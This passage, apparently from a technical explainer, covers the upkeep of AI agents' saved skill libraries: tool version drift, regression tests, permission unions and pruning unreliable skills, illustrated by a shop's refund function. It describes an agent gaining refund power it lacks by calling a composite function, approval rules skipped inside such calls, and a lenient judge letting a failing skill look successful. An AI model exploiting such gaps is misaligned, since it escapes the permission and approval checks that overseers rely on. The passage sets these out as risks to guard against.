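Cheng and colleagues ran the combined skills on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. Telling agents which files each step should produce, and which later steps needed them, raised success by 6.5 to 11.4 points compared with supplying the skills alone. Specifying only the order of the steps added less than one point in two of the three combinations of model and harness. In a task that involved copying dates and totals from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 succeeded only when told to save the text of each receipt first. In one of those runs, it went back to the saved text, corrected the extracted data and rebuilt the spreadsheet. People wrote these instructions, so an agent that has to work out how the steps connect may gain less.

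### Keeping a library in working order

A function that passed its test can stop working when a tool changes. If the order system starts numbering lines from 0 instead of 1, an agent that has learned to pass line 1 for the kettle will refund the cups, and the function will report success. In SEAR, a robot program that succeeded in 94.4% of trials fell to 9% after somebody moved the camera, because nothing in the program checked the camera's position. The shop should record which version of each tool a function was tested with, and rerun the function's tests whenever one of those tools changes.

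Agents can help update outdated saved skills but still miss a lot. In a test on software projects whose releases had made some saved skills out of date, the best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating them.

Each change to a function should create a new version, so that the shop can go back to the old one. The tests also have to cover more than the case that prompted the change. In one robotics project, a developer agent extended a routine for microwaves to every appliance. The change passed its own test, but tasks that involved putting objects on a stove then succeeded 79 fewer times. Restoring the old version reversed the loss.

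Permissions need attention because a function combines the powers of its parts:

> permissions(function) = permissions(part 1) ∪ … ∪ permissions(part n)

`refund_one_item` has to read customer and order records, pay money and send email. If it runs with its own permissions, an agent that may not issue refunds can issue them by calling the function, making it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The harness should therefore check, before the function starts, that the caller holds every permission on the list. If the function lost its permission to send email halfway through, Dana would be paid but not notified. Monitors and approval rules also have to apply to each call inside the function. Otherwise, a refund that needs a manager's approval could go out without it.

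A person should review new functions and check the results as well as the number of changes. In a study of 123 rounds of automatic skill improvement, the agent made 847 proposals and accepted 57 changes. One function grew to 3,056 lines, but the robot never completed its task in 486 attempts.

Some libraries add procedures but never remove them. Li and colleagues note that Voyager had no way to remove a procedure. They also note that a version of RoboBridge that added entries without revising old ones scored 44% and 57% on two sets of tasks, while the full system scored 83% and 94%. HiMeco suspends unreliable skills, based on separate counts of how often each one ran properly, met its evidence checks and led to a right answer. Such counts depend on an accurate judge. If the judge marks too many failures as successes, a skill that never works can score high enough to stay in the library, and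 more trials won't correct this.

The shop can instead use its own records of payments and emails to decide when to remove a function, and suspend the function as soon as a record contradicts the contract. Before deleting `refund_one_item`, the shop has to find any other saved procedures that call it and put `issue_refund` back in the agent's list of tools.
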